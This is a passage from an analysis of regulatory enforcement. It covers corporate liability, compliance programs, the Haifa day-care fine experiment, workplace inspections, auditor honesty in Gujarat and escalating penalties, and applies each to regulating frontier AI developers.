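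Getting firms to report violations requires an even larger difference between the full and reduced fines. Suppose a firm that has found a violation pays a reduced fine of 20 if it reports it. If the authorities have a 10 percent chance of finding the violation anyway, staying silent is cheaper on average unless the full fine is above 200, which many firms couldn't pay. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7 percent of organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm they had done.

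Arlen and Kraakman argue against forgiving such firms completely, because the firms would then have too little reason to invest in prevention and would expand risky activities without paying for the harm. Keeping part of the fine also stops violations from becoming profitable, which some discounts for confessing allowed.

Another way to encourage monitoring is to stop prosecutors from using its findings. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had given companies some legal privilege for their environmental audits. But such a privilege also protects the employees who broke the rules, and it does nothing to make firms report.

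In 1991, the United States adopted Sentencing Guidelines that reduce fines for companies with effective compliance programs. Arlen and Kraakman approved of the general structure but judged that it gave firms too little incentive to monitor, investigate and report. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, adds that the reductions are particularly inadequate for crimes committed by managers of large firms, where company investigations matter most. This would be a serious weakness in a system for AI developers, since senior managers decide when to release a model.

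### When firms buy the credit cheaply

The remedy depends on whether courts can distinguish real monitoring from imitation. Suppose the firm can spend 2 on training sessions and written policies that earn the reduced fine but have no effect on violations or detection. It then expects to pay 2 + 30 + 20 = 52, compared with 60 for real monitoring, so it buys the imitation and violations stay at 10.

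Courts can prevent this without being very good at spotting imitations. If they recognize an imitation with probability q and impose the full fine of 80, the firm expects to pay 52 + 60q, so real monitoring is cheaper once q is above about 13 percent. With a full fine of 200, the threshold is only about 4 percent. A stricter standard raises the threshold. If it doubled the cost of real monitoring to 10 without making it more effective, courts would have to recognize about 22 percent of imitations when the full fine is 80.

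William Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that courts and prosecutors cannot make this distinction. (He is not the Laufer who modeled weak AI rules.) In his account, firms treat compliance as insurance. They spend the minimum needed to persuade prosecutors that a "wayward" employee committed any crime, which shifts liability from the company to its subordinates. The company then has less reason to be careful, just as an insured homeowner may take fewer precautions against fire. If senior managers also quietly tolerate violations while pressing for results, violations increase. Laufer's paradox is that spending on compliance leads to more lawbreaking.

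Laufer cites a survey in which 78 percent of respondents named legal protection as a principal benefit of a code of ethics, which supports the claim about motives. He also cites research finding that codes rarely change how employees behave, though he calls the evidence on codes written for particular firms and industries equivocal. In a survey covering 1,694 large and medium-sized American firms, 27 percent of respondents said their organization knowingly broke the law at least sometimes. These findings suggest that much compliance is cosmetic, but not that it makes firms behave worse.

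Laufer bases his account of senior managers' role on case histories and on a survey of middle managers by the criminologist Marshall Clinard, in which 71 percent said top management knew about illegal conduct. Middle managers have an obvious reason to blame their superiors, but they are also well placed to know what happened.

The step from buying compliance to taking less care is an analogy with insurance. Laufer cites no comparison of how careful firms were before and after they bought a program. An increase in recorded violations would be weak evidence for the paradox, because firms that monitor more also find more. His own summary of what to expect is milder than the paradox:

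| | Managers tolerate violations | Managers don't tolerate violations |
|---|---|---|
| Low spending on compliance | Most violations | Few violations |
| High spending on compliance | Moderate violations | Few violations |

In this table, firms with tolerant managers still do better if they spend more on compliance, but the spending achieves less than it appears to, and the managers' attitude matters more than the budget. This weaker claim fits the evidence better.

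William Laufer wants prosecutors to stop rewarding compliance programs and leave that decision to sentencing judges, or else agree with regulators on specific tests of effectiveness. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, Arlen warns that companies would never report themselves if the authorities punished every company they caught as severely as the law allows. These positions are easier to reconcile if companies get credit mainly for reporting violations, because officials can tell whether a company reported a violation much more easily than whether its training program works. However, credit for reporting does little to make a company look for violations it could remain unaware of.

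### Managers don't pay the company's fine

Even if the fine gives the company a good reason to monitor, its managers may not want to. Arlen and Kraakman note that managers of publicly traded firms bear much of the cost of monitoring but don't directly pay the company's fines. A head of engineering whose budget pays for test logs, and whose bonus depends on release dates, may see only the cost. Arlen and Kraakman cite research by Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen that found publicly traded firms were more likely to commit crimes when managers owned less of the company. They conclude that divided interests weaken every form of corporate liability but do not change which form is best. Fixing the problem may require giving the managers themselves incentives to monitor.

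Managerial disengagement means that managers stop paying attention to compliance and supporting it, often while the formal procedures stay in place. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell 2017) describes something close to this at General Motors. A weak part in the ignition switch of some cars let the engine cut out while people were driving, which also disabled the air bags. About 124 people probably died as a result. For nearly nine years, the company held meetings, investigated accidents and defended lawsuits without fixing the problem. Employees joked about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that somebody should act and then nobody did. No stricter rule had driven the managers away from safety, so the case is an example of disengagement but not evidence of what causes it.

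Buell explains why criminal law rarely holds managers personally liable, though that seems the natural response. Convicting them usually requires an act or decision that led directly to the harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, prosecutors charged two BP employees on the rig with manslaughter, but the courts dismissed those charges. One of the two pleaded guilty to a pollution offense and a jury acquitted the other. More senior managers in such a company seem more responsible for its priorities but knew less about the particular danger. Buell sees criminal liability for the company as a second-best way of influencing managers.

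Liability that depends on what managers knew also gives them a reason to avoid finding out about violations. After hearings on price-fixing in the electrical industry, Senator Estes Kefauver complained in 1961 that top executives often "wink" at violations and take care not to know about them. Making managers liable for every detected violation creates the problem that Arlen describes for companies, because looking for violations increases the number that come to light. Punishing managers for failing to look would avoid this, if somebody can judge whether they looked properly. As in Admati and colleagues' model, companies may also compensate managers for the risk with higher pay or insurance.

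According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen favors prosecuting responsible officers and opposes letting a company escape liability because it has a compliance program. For AI developers, the equivalent might be requiring a named executive to sign off on a release and the evidence behind it. This would make it harder for the executive to plead ignorance, but it might also lead a cautious executive to demand more documents without reading them more carefully.

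### Condemnation, legitimacy and box-ticking

The models so far assume that everyone in the firm weighs costs against benefits. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, draw on psychology to argue that law also works by expressing condemnation. People care about being good and looking good to others, so a law that marks something as wrong can discourage it even when punishment is unlikely. But most ethical decisions are quick and intuitive, and people tend to interpret a situation in a way that lets them do what benefits them and still think well of themselves.

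Companies can make it easier to break rules. Managers may present the law as an unnecessary obstacle to profit, or overlook violations by their best performers. They may put staff under so much time pressure that nobody stops to think. People feel less guilt when a group shares a decision, and loyalty to the team can make breaking a rule feel generous. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen says that believing one's work serves a social purpose can make a person "morally blind". This is a particular risk for AI developers whose staff believe they are making the technology safe for everyone.

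Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that the law should punish companies for all their employees' misconduct and reward them substantially for reporting it and cooperating, but not exempt them for having a compliance program. They also want a high chance of detection, because moral pressure alone won't stop people who can profit without fear of being caught. Unlike the cost-benefit models, their account suggests that how a regulator justifies a standard matters as well as how strict it is. If employees see their colleagues ignoring a very strict rule, they may conclude that breaking it isn't really wrong.

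Legitimacy is the related belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and has made it reasonably. The compliance condition can include it. In the worked example of falling compliance, the expected penalty was 0.25. If managers would also spend up to 0.15 to obey a rule they considered reasonable, every firm would meet a standard of 0.60, which costs the least efficient firm 0.36. If managers considered a standard of 0.63 unreasonable, they would no longer spend the extra 0.15, and only 63 percent of firms would comply. Average safety would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, although the standard had risen by only 5 percent. With fines alone, raising the standard from 0.60 to 0.63 would cut compliance from 69 to 63 percent.

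The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strict a rule would have to be before managers of AI companies lost respect for it, or whether they would lose it suddenly. A strict rule aimed at an obvious danger might instead earn more respect than a lax one that everyone thinks is for show. Experiments on whether fines reduce goodwill test part of this idea.

The form of a rule may matter more than its strictness. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a detailed rule that requires developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. A company could do this badly, or for reasons unrelated to safety, and still comply. Each additional detailed requirement can also take staff time away from risks the rules don't list.

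Principles leave more to the company's judgment than detailed rules do, so they depend more on managers who care. They are also harder to verify, which worsens the problem William Laufer describes. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that courts can check lasting measures, such as locks and recordings, more easily than human effort. A regulator could therefore write a detailed rule on keeping test logs, and use a principle, backed by expert review, for how hard testers must try to find dangerous behavior.

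Large fines don't solve this problem. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act encourages firms to avoid as much of the Act as possible, while penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue encourage them to obey its wording. These incentives favor what lawyers call avoision, which lies between legal avoidance and illegal evasion.

### What each account predicts

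All of these accounts can explain why a stricter standard might produce less safety, but they predict different things along the way:

| Explanation | What happens as the standard gets stricter | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs more than the expected penalty | Firms with the highest costs stop complying first | A higher expected penalty |
| Monitoring exposes the firm | Firms look for and report fewer violations but keep investing in prevention | Lower fines for firms that monitor and report |
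| Firms buy credit cheaply | Programs and paperwork grow while violations don't fall, and blame moves to junior staff | Better checks on whether programs work |
| Managers don't pay the fine | Support falls most where managers own little of the firm and their budgets pay for compliance | Pay or personal duties linked to compliance |
| Managers lose respect for the rule | Effort falls even on cheap tasks, and perhaps on other rules too | A better-justified rule |
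| Staff tick boxes | Work on listed tasks improves while work on unlisted risks declines | Expert review of results |

These explanations differ most clearly in the predicted effect of raising the fine while keeping the standard fixed. If compliance costs too much, safety should improve. If monitoring exposes the firm to penalties, the firm should monitor less, unless it also gets a larger discount for monitoring. If managers have lost respect for the rule, a higher fine may restore the work the rule lists but not the voluntary effort.

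A regulator who counts only reported violations can't tell whether firms are behaving better or have stopped looking for violations, because the count falls in both cases. Inspecting a random sample of firms, including some that report nothing, would help. So would recording how much safety work developers do beyond what the rules require, since a firm that only wants credit for complying has no reason to do any.

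## Experiments on fines, inspections and audits

Some experiments can show whether a fine weakens people's willingness to obey. If a researcher randomly chooses who faces a fine, an inspection or a new kind of audit, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the treatment. Ordinary enforcement records rarely allow this comparison, because inspectors tend to visit firms they already suspect.

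### A fine that made parents later

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centers cancelled the fine after 12 weeks.

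Averaging the results for the individual centers gives the following numbers of late arrivals per center per week:

| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

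Lateness doubled while the fine was in force and stayed high afterwards. The result is unlikely to be luck, even though the sample is small. Every center with the fine had a larger increase than any center without it. If the fine had no effect and six of the ten centers were picked at random to have it, that would happen only one time in 210. The researchers started with 12 centers and dropped two with incomplete records, which weakens this calculation a little. Most parents stayed punctual throughout. A typical center had about 34 children, so even at the end nearly nine in ten pickups were on time.

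The compliance condition predicts the opposite. Detection was certain, so raising the expected penalty from nothing to 10 shekels should have made more parents punctual. The result makes sense if parents were already obeying for other reasons. Suppose a parent would go to 25 shekels' worth of trouble to avoid keeping a teacher waiting. If the fine replaces that motive, the parent will go to only 10 shekels' worth of trouble and will be late more often. On this account, a 30-shekel fine would have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have ended the lateness, and theirs was smaller than the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. They tested only one amount, so the study doesn't show how large a fine must be to deter lateness.

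Gneezy and Rustichini mainly attribute the increase in lateness to what parents learned from the fine, not to a loss of goodwill. The contract didn't mention late pickups, so parents could imagine that repeated lateness might lead to something serious, such as the center refusing to keep their child. From the fine, they could infer that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing the center's reaction. It didn't fall when the fine ended, because parents still had no reason to expect anything worse.

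The two explanations lead to different advice for a safety regulator. If fines make firms see a violation as something they can pay for, the regulator should make clear that paying doesn't make the violation acceptable. If firms learn from fines how lenient the regulator is, publishing a scale of modest fines could do harm unless the regulator can also impose a more serious sanction, such as stopping a release, and firms believe the regulator would use it.

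### Replications and criticism

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a repeat of the experiment in ten more centers over 18 weeks. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested changes to the design, and the managers agreed to let him call them with questions about the study. The researchers recorded each family's lateness, where the original study had only totals for each center. Lateness again rose in the six centers with a 10-shekel fine and stayed constant in the four without. Lateness in the fined centers rose further after the fine ended, and this time the increase was statistically significant. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

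This makes a fluke less likely, but the same researchers ran both studies, used the same small fine and never published the second study in a journal. By contrast, when researchers described the day-care situation to people online and randomly varied the fine, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual. They answered similarly about a fine for underreporting income on a tax return. But people may not predict their own behavior well, especially if a fine changes how they see the situation only after they experience it.

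A laboratory experiment suggests why studies might disagree. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on the group, they paid the partner no fine, a small fine or a fine proportional to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the fine made selfish participants work more and participants who cared about others work less.

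Kornhauser and colleagues then had participants pay the fine to the experimenter instead of the partner. In that version, the fine raised compliance among participants who cared about others. Participants apparently saw paying the partner as buying the right to stop working, and paying the experimenter as a punishment. At the day-care centers, the owner collected the fine along with the monthly fee, so it looked much like a charge for extra hours.

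These results give a reason to keep fines on AI developers separate from anything that looks like a license fee. They also suggest that a fine's effect depends on how many people in a company would have obeyed without it. This is the goodwill term in the compliance condition, and nobody has measured it in an AI company. A parent's decision to arrive late is also very different from a decision by executives and lawyers, who may treat every fine as a price from the start.

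### Minimum requirements and effort

A rule that sets a minimum can also reduce effort. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired people as worker and employer. The worker started with 120 points and could give any number of them to the employer, who received twice that number. Before the worker chose, the employer could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment, or set no minimum. A worker who cared only about points would give as little as possible, so imposing a minimum should have helped the employer.

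Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum. Many said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Employers' earnings did not consistently rise or fall as the minimum increased. To see why, suppose half of the workers always give as little as they can. The other half would freely give 30 points, but they give only the minimum if the employer imposes one.

| Minimum | Average contribution | Employer's average earnings |
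|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |

A minimum of 5 reduces the employer's earnings by two-thirds, and only a minimum above 15 does better than none. Laufer and colleagues' model of weak AI rules shows a similar pattern. In their model a weak rule lets a selfish firm shift safety work onto another firm, whereas in the experiment it offends people who would have done more than it required.

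Of the experiments on motivation, this one comes closest to varying the strictness of a standard, but even its strictest minimum was only a sixth of the worker's points. The employer could also measure effort easily by counting points. Much of a safety team's useful work is hard to count, and a manager who insists on the countable part may get less of the rest.

Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, found something like this among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Performance fell when the researchers introduced a control mechanism partway through a working relationship. The drop was mostly on difficult tasks and among workers who had reasons other than money for doing the job well, and performance on simple tasks didn't change. By analogy, closer supervision might leave routine test logs as good as before but make the search for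 unexpected dangers less thorough, although short online tasks are very different from a career in AI safety. However, in at least one other online experiment, control by a human raised performance, while control by an algorithm did not.

### Randomly chosen workplace inspections

Experiments on firms come closer to what a regulator does. California's workplace safety agency picks some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) uses this random selection to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

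The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Firms that fear inspectors might record fewer injuries even if just as many occur, but an injury is harder to hide once the worker has claimed compensation. The drop in compensation costs therefore suggests that injuries probably did become rarer or less severe. Inspections may still have had costs that the study didn't detect. A study with 818 workplaces could miss a small effect on jobs, and some compliance costs, such as managers' time, might not show up in any of the outcomes.

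A cost-benefit model can use this result directly. An inspection that removes 9 percent of expected harm is worth making if that harm is more than about 11 times the inspection's total cost to everyone. Using 9 percent for AI would be a mistake, because these inspectors knew what an unguarded machine looks like and the harm was common enough to count. Auditors of frontier AI have neither advantage when they assess catastrophic risks.

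The study doesn't measure the effect of the probability of detection in the compliance condition. That probability affects a firm before anyone visits, and firms in both groups had faced the same chance of inspection. If the threat alone made all of them more careful, the comparison would miss that benefit because both groups would share it. Alternatively, as in Lukyanov's model, firms that weren't visited might have concluded that inspectors rarely come and become more careless. The comparison would then overstate the effect of a visit. To measure how firms respond to the threat, a researcher would have to tell randomly chosen firms that their chance of inspection had changed.

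An inspection can include advice, an order to fix a hazard and a fine. The study measures their combined effect under one set of safety rules, so it can't show whether a regulator should spend more on advice or on fines, or whether those rules were too strict.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Inspections and audits deter firms only if the findings are reported accurately. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay a private auditor to check their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, who were paid from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements.

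Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. Duflo and colleagues found that plants in the treatment group then reduced their pollution. This result matters most for the models because it shows that firms respond when auditors report more honestly, even if the law and the pollution limit stay the same.

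The honesty of auditors affects how strict a standard should be. In the worked example of falling compliance, the strictest standard that every firm obeys is the square root of the expected penalty. Suppose the expected penalty is 0.25 when auditors report four violations in five, which makes that standard 0.5. If they report only one in five, the expected penalty falls to a quarter of that, and the standard falls to 0.25. A regulator who believed the auditors' reports would probably make the mistake of tightening the standard, because nearly every firm would seem to be meeting it.

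The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors, paying them centrally or checking their work. The combination would be harder to copy for AI. Technicians could check an auditor's readings by measuring a chimney again, but there is no equally settled way to measure whether a model is safe. If only a handful of developers need audits, an auditor assigned to one of them this year will have a reason to be lenient, because it will want work from the others next year. Central payment wouldn't remove that reason if developers also buy consulting or research from the same firms.

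One lesson is easier to transfer to AI. Honestly reported measurements would not usually cluster just below a limit, so the clustering was a warning. A regulator who sets a numerical limit for AI, such as a maximum failure rate on a test, could look for the same pattern in developers' results without knowing the true failure rates. The pattern wouldn't prove fraud, because developers who stop working on safety as soon as they pass would also produce it. Rerunning a sample of the tests would help to distinguish the two.

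### More inspections with less discretion

The same four economists ran a second experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections among those plants at random rather than at officials' discretion. This should have doubled the expected penalty for those plants, but their compliance improved only slightly.

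The researchers' explanation is that officials were already good at choosing which plants to inspect. The regulator's own inspections found more extreme violators than the random ones did. The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's choices and concluded that an inspection officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be the dirtiest might get ten.

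The probability of detection therefore varies from firm to firm. It is near zero for a plant that officials never suspect, and an extra random visit changes little at a plant that was already nearly clean. The threefold estimate depends on the researchers' model, whereas they observed the small improvement in compliance directly.

Random inspections nevertheless worked in California. The two results don't conflict, because the effect of inspections depends as much on which firms are eligible as on how the agency picks among them. If most eligible firms have hazards worth fixing, a random visit will usually find something. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a US federal program that narrows the pool to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate.

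Officials who choose which firms to inspect may spare those they like or depend on. Discretion seems to have been worth that risk in Gujarat, but officials there could draw on experience with many similar plants, while a new AI regulator would have few past violations to guide its choices. Choosing some inspections at random would be less efficient in the short run, but it would let the regulator check whether its officials' suspicions were right, and firms couldn't avoid a visit just by seeming respectable.

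### Why none of this measures the best stringency

The experiments on firms varied how a regulator enforced a standard, not the standard itself. Even a study that varied the standard could mislead if it tested only two levels. In the worked example of falling compliance, a standard of 0.25, which every firm would meet, gives the same average safety as a standard of 1. An experiment comparing these two would find no difference, although a standard of 0.5 would give twice the average safety of either. If safety can rise and then fall as the standard gets stricter, an experiment needs to test several levels, and therefore needs many firms.

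There are so few frontier developers that an experiment on them would find it hard to rule out chance. If a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for a stricter rule, there would be 20 possible choices, so even if all three improved by more than any of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. With five developers, two of them under the stricter rule, it would be one time in ten. The day-care study was small, but it had 210 possible choices.

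Developers also respond to each other, which parents at different day-care centers mostly don't. If the stricter rule slowed three developers and the other three hurried to take their customers, the experiment would measure both changes at once. The rule could then look good because the other three had become more careless.

Random assignment within a company would avoid some of these problems. A regulator could require a developer to submit the results of 200 safety tests, tell it in advance which 100, chosen at random, might be repeated, and have outsiders repeat 50 of those. Comparing the reported results for the two groups of 100 would show whether the prospect of checking changed them. Like the first Gujarat study, this would measure the honesty of testing, and it would provide 200 observations from a single firm. It would not measure the effect of a stricter standard, because a standard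 that applies to the whole company can't differ from one test to the next.

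## Studies of firms in other regulated industries

Ordinary records cover many more firms and years than the experiments did, and some include changes in the rules. They are harder to interpret, though, because regulators choose whom to inspect and punish. Gray and Deily (1996) found that more enforcement at American steel mills led to more compliance, but more compliance led to less enforcement. A researcher who simply compared heavily and lightly inspected mills would mix the two effects and might conclude that inspections reduce compliance.

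### Harrington's puzzle

The compliance condition predicts that firms will ignore a costly rule when inspections are rare and fines are small. In the 1980s, the economist Winston Harrington and others noticed that American polluters seemed not to behave this way. Cohen (1998) reports in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* that the median administrative fine from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000. Yet official figures showed that most polluters complied most of the time. In the pulp and paper industry, average compliance was 75 percent between 1982 and 1985.

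Harrington's 1988 explanation was that regulators treat firms differently depending on their records. Suppose compliance costs a firm $10,000 a quarter and the largest legal fine is $15,000. If the regulator inspects every firm in 40 percent of quarters, the expected penalty is $6,000 a quarter and no firm complies. Now suppose the regulator keeps two lists. It inspects firms on the ordinary list in 20 percent of quarters and moves any violators it finds to a watch list without fining them. It inspects firms on the watch list in half of all quarters, fines violators $15,000, and returns a firm to the ordinary list after one in five clean inspections, on average.

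A firm that always violates ends up on the watch list permanently and pays an average of $7,500 a quarter. Its average cost falls to about $6,700 if it complies while on the list and violates again once it is off. It then spends two-thirds of its time on the list. The regulator still inspects 40 percent of the time and never collects a fine, but compliance rises from zero to 67 percent. The scheme works only if the firm cares about future quarters nearly as much as the present one.

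Cohen lists other possible reasons for high compliance. In one survey, small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated the chance that the government would monitor them. Customers and local communities may also punish polluters. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), writing about paper mills, note that researchers outside economics stress social norms and a corporate culture that encourages compliance. In the compliance condition, each of these factors would be either a goodwill term or a larger expected penalty.

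There may also be no puzzle, because official figures may overstate compliance. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, an earlier survey of enforcement, points out that when official data show 70 percent of firms complying, this means only that inspectors have not caught those firms doing anything wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 firms are violating. If inspectors visit all 100, published compliance is 60 percent. If they visit half, they will find about 20 violators, and published compliance rises to 80 percent. Cohen cites a 1979 US government audit which found that only 200 of 921 supposedly compliant sources really complied. Heyes gives a figure of 3 percent for what seems to be the same audit. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but either one would leave little compliance to explain.

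Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, found a different answer in Norwegian enforcement records. Minor violations were common and the authorities tolerated them, but firms that considered a serious violation faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. This could explain the apparent puzzle in the records, where serious violations were fairly rare even though inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they caught. The pattern is roughly what the compliance condition predicts. The study covers one country and doesn't isolate the effect of the threat, but it does show that the average fine can be a poor measure of F, because a threat that works leaves no fines in the records.

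If firms comply because regulators keep watch lists or save their threats for serious violations, they will obey a stricter standard than the average fine suggests. If instead the official compliance figures are wrong, firms may already be ignoring the standard, and tightening it could achieve little. A new AI regulator that estimated the expected penalty from the fines it had collected could err in either direction.

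### Inspections, fines and other plants

Magat and Viscusi (1990), in *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement*, followed American pulp and paper mills whose permits limited their water pollution. An inspection led to a lasting fall of about 20 percent in a mill's discharges of organic waste. The fall came after the inspection, so it can't have prompted the inspection. Some of it could still be chance, since a mill inspected because of an unusually bad quarter will often do better in the next one anyway.

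Fines also affect plants that don't receive them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found that one additional fine cut violations among a state's paper mills by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill. In a state with ten mills, a study of only the fined mill would therefore miss about nine-tenths of the benefit. Mills seem to learn from each other's fines how serious the regulator is, much as Lukyanov's firm learns from its own audits. The main doubt is whether states that issue a fine also get tougher in other ways at the same time, which would make the fine look more effective than it is.

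Shimshack and Ward later found that stronger enforcement can lead even compliant plants to cut their emissions to well below the legal limit, according to a 2019 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer. The experiments on control found the opposite among workers who were already trying hard. One difference is that a factory's emissions vary from day to day, so a plant that aims well below the limit is less likely to exceed it by accident. A developer whose test results vary from run to run might also leave a margin. The mill studies don't measure the staff's goodwill, so they can't rule out that enforcement reduced it without affecting emissions.

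Telle observes in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* that Norway's regulator checks both emission limits and institutional requirements, which concern how a firm manages its compliance, but seems to emphasize the institutional requirements. Firms may therefore have less reason to obey the emission limits. AI regulators could easily develop the same emphasis, because a missing document is easier to spot than an unsafe model.

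Enforcement also adds to the cost of a stricter standard. Heyes describes a study of US Coast Guard patrols which estimated that preventing one more gallon of spilled oil cost society $5.50, of which industry bore $3.98 and the Coast Guard $1.52. A regulator who counted only industry's costs would tighten the rule until preventing the last gallon avoided just $3.98 of harm, at a cost to society of $5.50.

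### Escalating penalties for repeat violators

The EPA uses a version of Harrington's watch list for air pollution. Blundell and colleagues describe a large Texas oil refinery where, in 2011, workers closed a valve that should have been open, and a pipe leaked benzene and other chemicals. The regulator designated the refinery a high priority violator. In 2012, it fined the refinery twice as much for a small release as it had for similar ones before the leak. The extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it returned to normal status in 2013.

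Blundell and colleagues estimated the effects of escalation using records of inspections, fines, violations and investments from 2007 to 2013. The data contain more than 2.5 million observations, each covering one plant in one quarter. In their model, each plant decides when to invest, given how its regulator has treated plants in each status. Enforcement differs between EPA regions and industries, so the benefit of investing differs too. The researchers inferred plants' costs from how investment responded to these differences.

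In the 2019 draft, high priority status cost a plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, an inspection as much as a fine of $8,200, and a new investment as much as a fine of $480,000. Avoiding the status alone would take 11 years to repay the investment, so most of the incentive to invest has to come from the inspections and fines that come with the status.

Blundell and colleagues (2020) estimate that removing the escalation of fines for repeat violators would raise pollution damages by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. Fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damages the same without escalation. An AI regulator with a low limit on fines could therefore gain a lot by making them depend on a developer's record.

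Nobody observed what would happen without escalation, so the estimates depend on the model, which holds the regulator's behavior fixed in each scenario. The 2019 draft put the first figure at 267 percent, which shows how much such estimates can change between versions of the same study. The draft also concluded that even steeper escalation would do little, which suggests that escalation, like larger fines, has diminishing returns.

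Escalation is of limited use for AI because it relies on the regulator catching small violations before a large one happens. The refinery's earlier releases were only a nuisance, so the regulator could treat them leniently. If an AI developer's first serious violation might be a catastrophe, the regulator will have no record to escalate from, so the threat of a severe penalty has to exist from the start.

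### Evidence that stricter rules can achieve less

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) provides the closest thing to direct evidence of a non-monotonic response. It compared American manufacturers that expected to pay different amounts for injuries caused by their products. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more innovation at low to moderate levels and less at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised the share of sales that firms spent on research and development by about 15 percent.

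A plausible reason is that moderate liability encourages firms to design safer products, while very high liability makes new products too risky to sell. But liability costs weren't assigned to these firms at random. Introducing many new products may itself attract lawsuits, which would produce a positive relationship even if liability had no effect on innovation. The decline depends on the firms with the highest liability costs, which may be unusual in other ways. The study also measures innovation rather than safety, and a firm that stops developing new products may be depriving its customers of safer ones or sparing them from dangerous ones. The study is therefore good evidence that firms' response to liability can change direction as liability rises, but it can't show how strict an AI safety standard would have to be before it started to reduce safety.

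Banning a legal option can also push people towards a worse illegal one. Cohen cites Sigman's estimate that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring reuse or recycling would significantly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than legal disposal. This is an empirical example of the effect in the dumping model that Heyes described. The equivalent for AI would be a rule so strict that people switched from a supervised commercial model to an unsupervised copy of another one.

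Firms and local governments also respond to monitoring schedules. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air quality monitors run only one day in six, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days and found significantly worse air quality, especially in cities at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time pollution cuts to the schedule.

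This is the strongest causal evidence in this group of studies, because the weather and the economy don't follow a six-day cycle and it is hard to think of another explanation for the pattern. The concentration in places close to breaking the standard suggests that a stricter standard causes more evasion, but the study doesn't show this. A regulator that tests AI models only on a known date before release gives developers a similarly predictable schedule.

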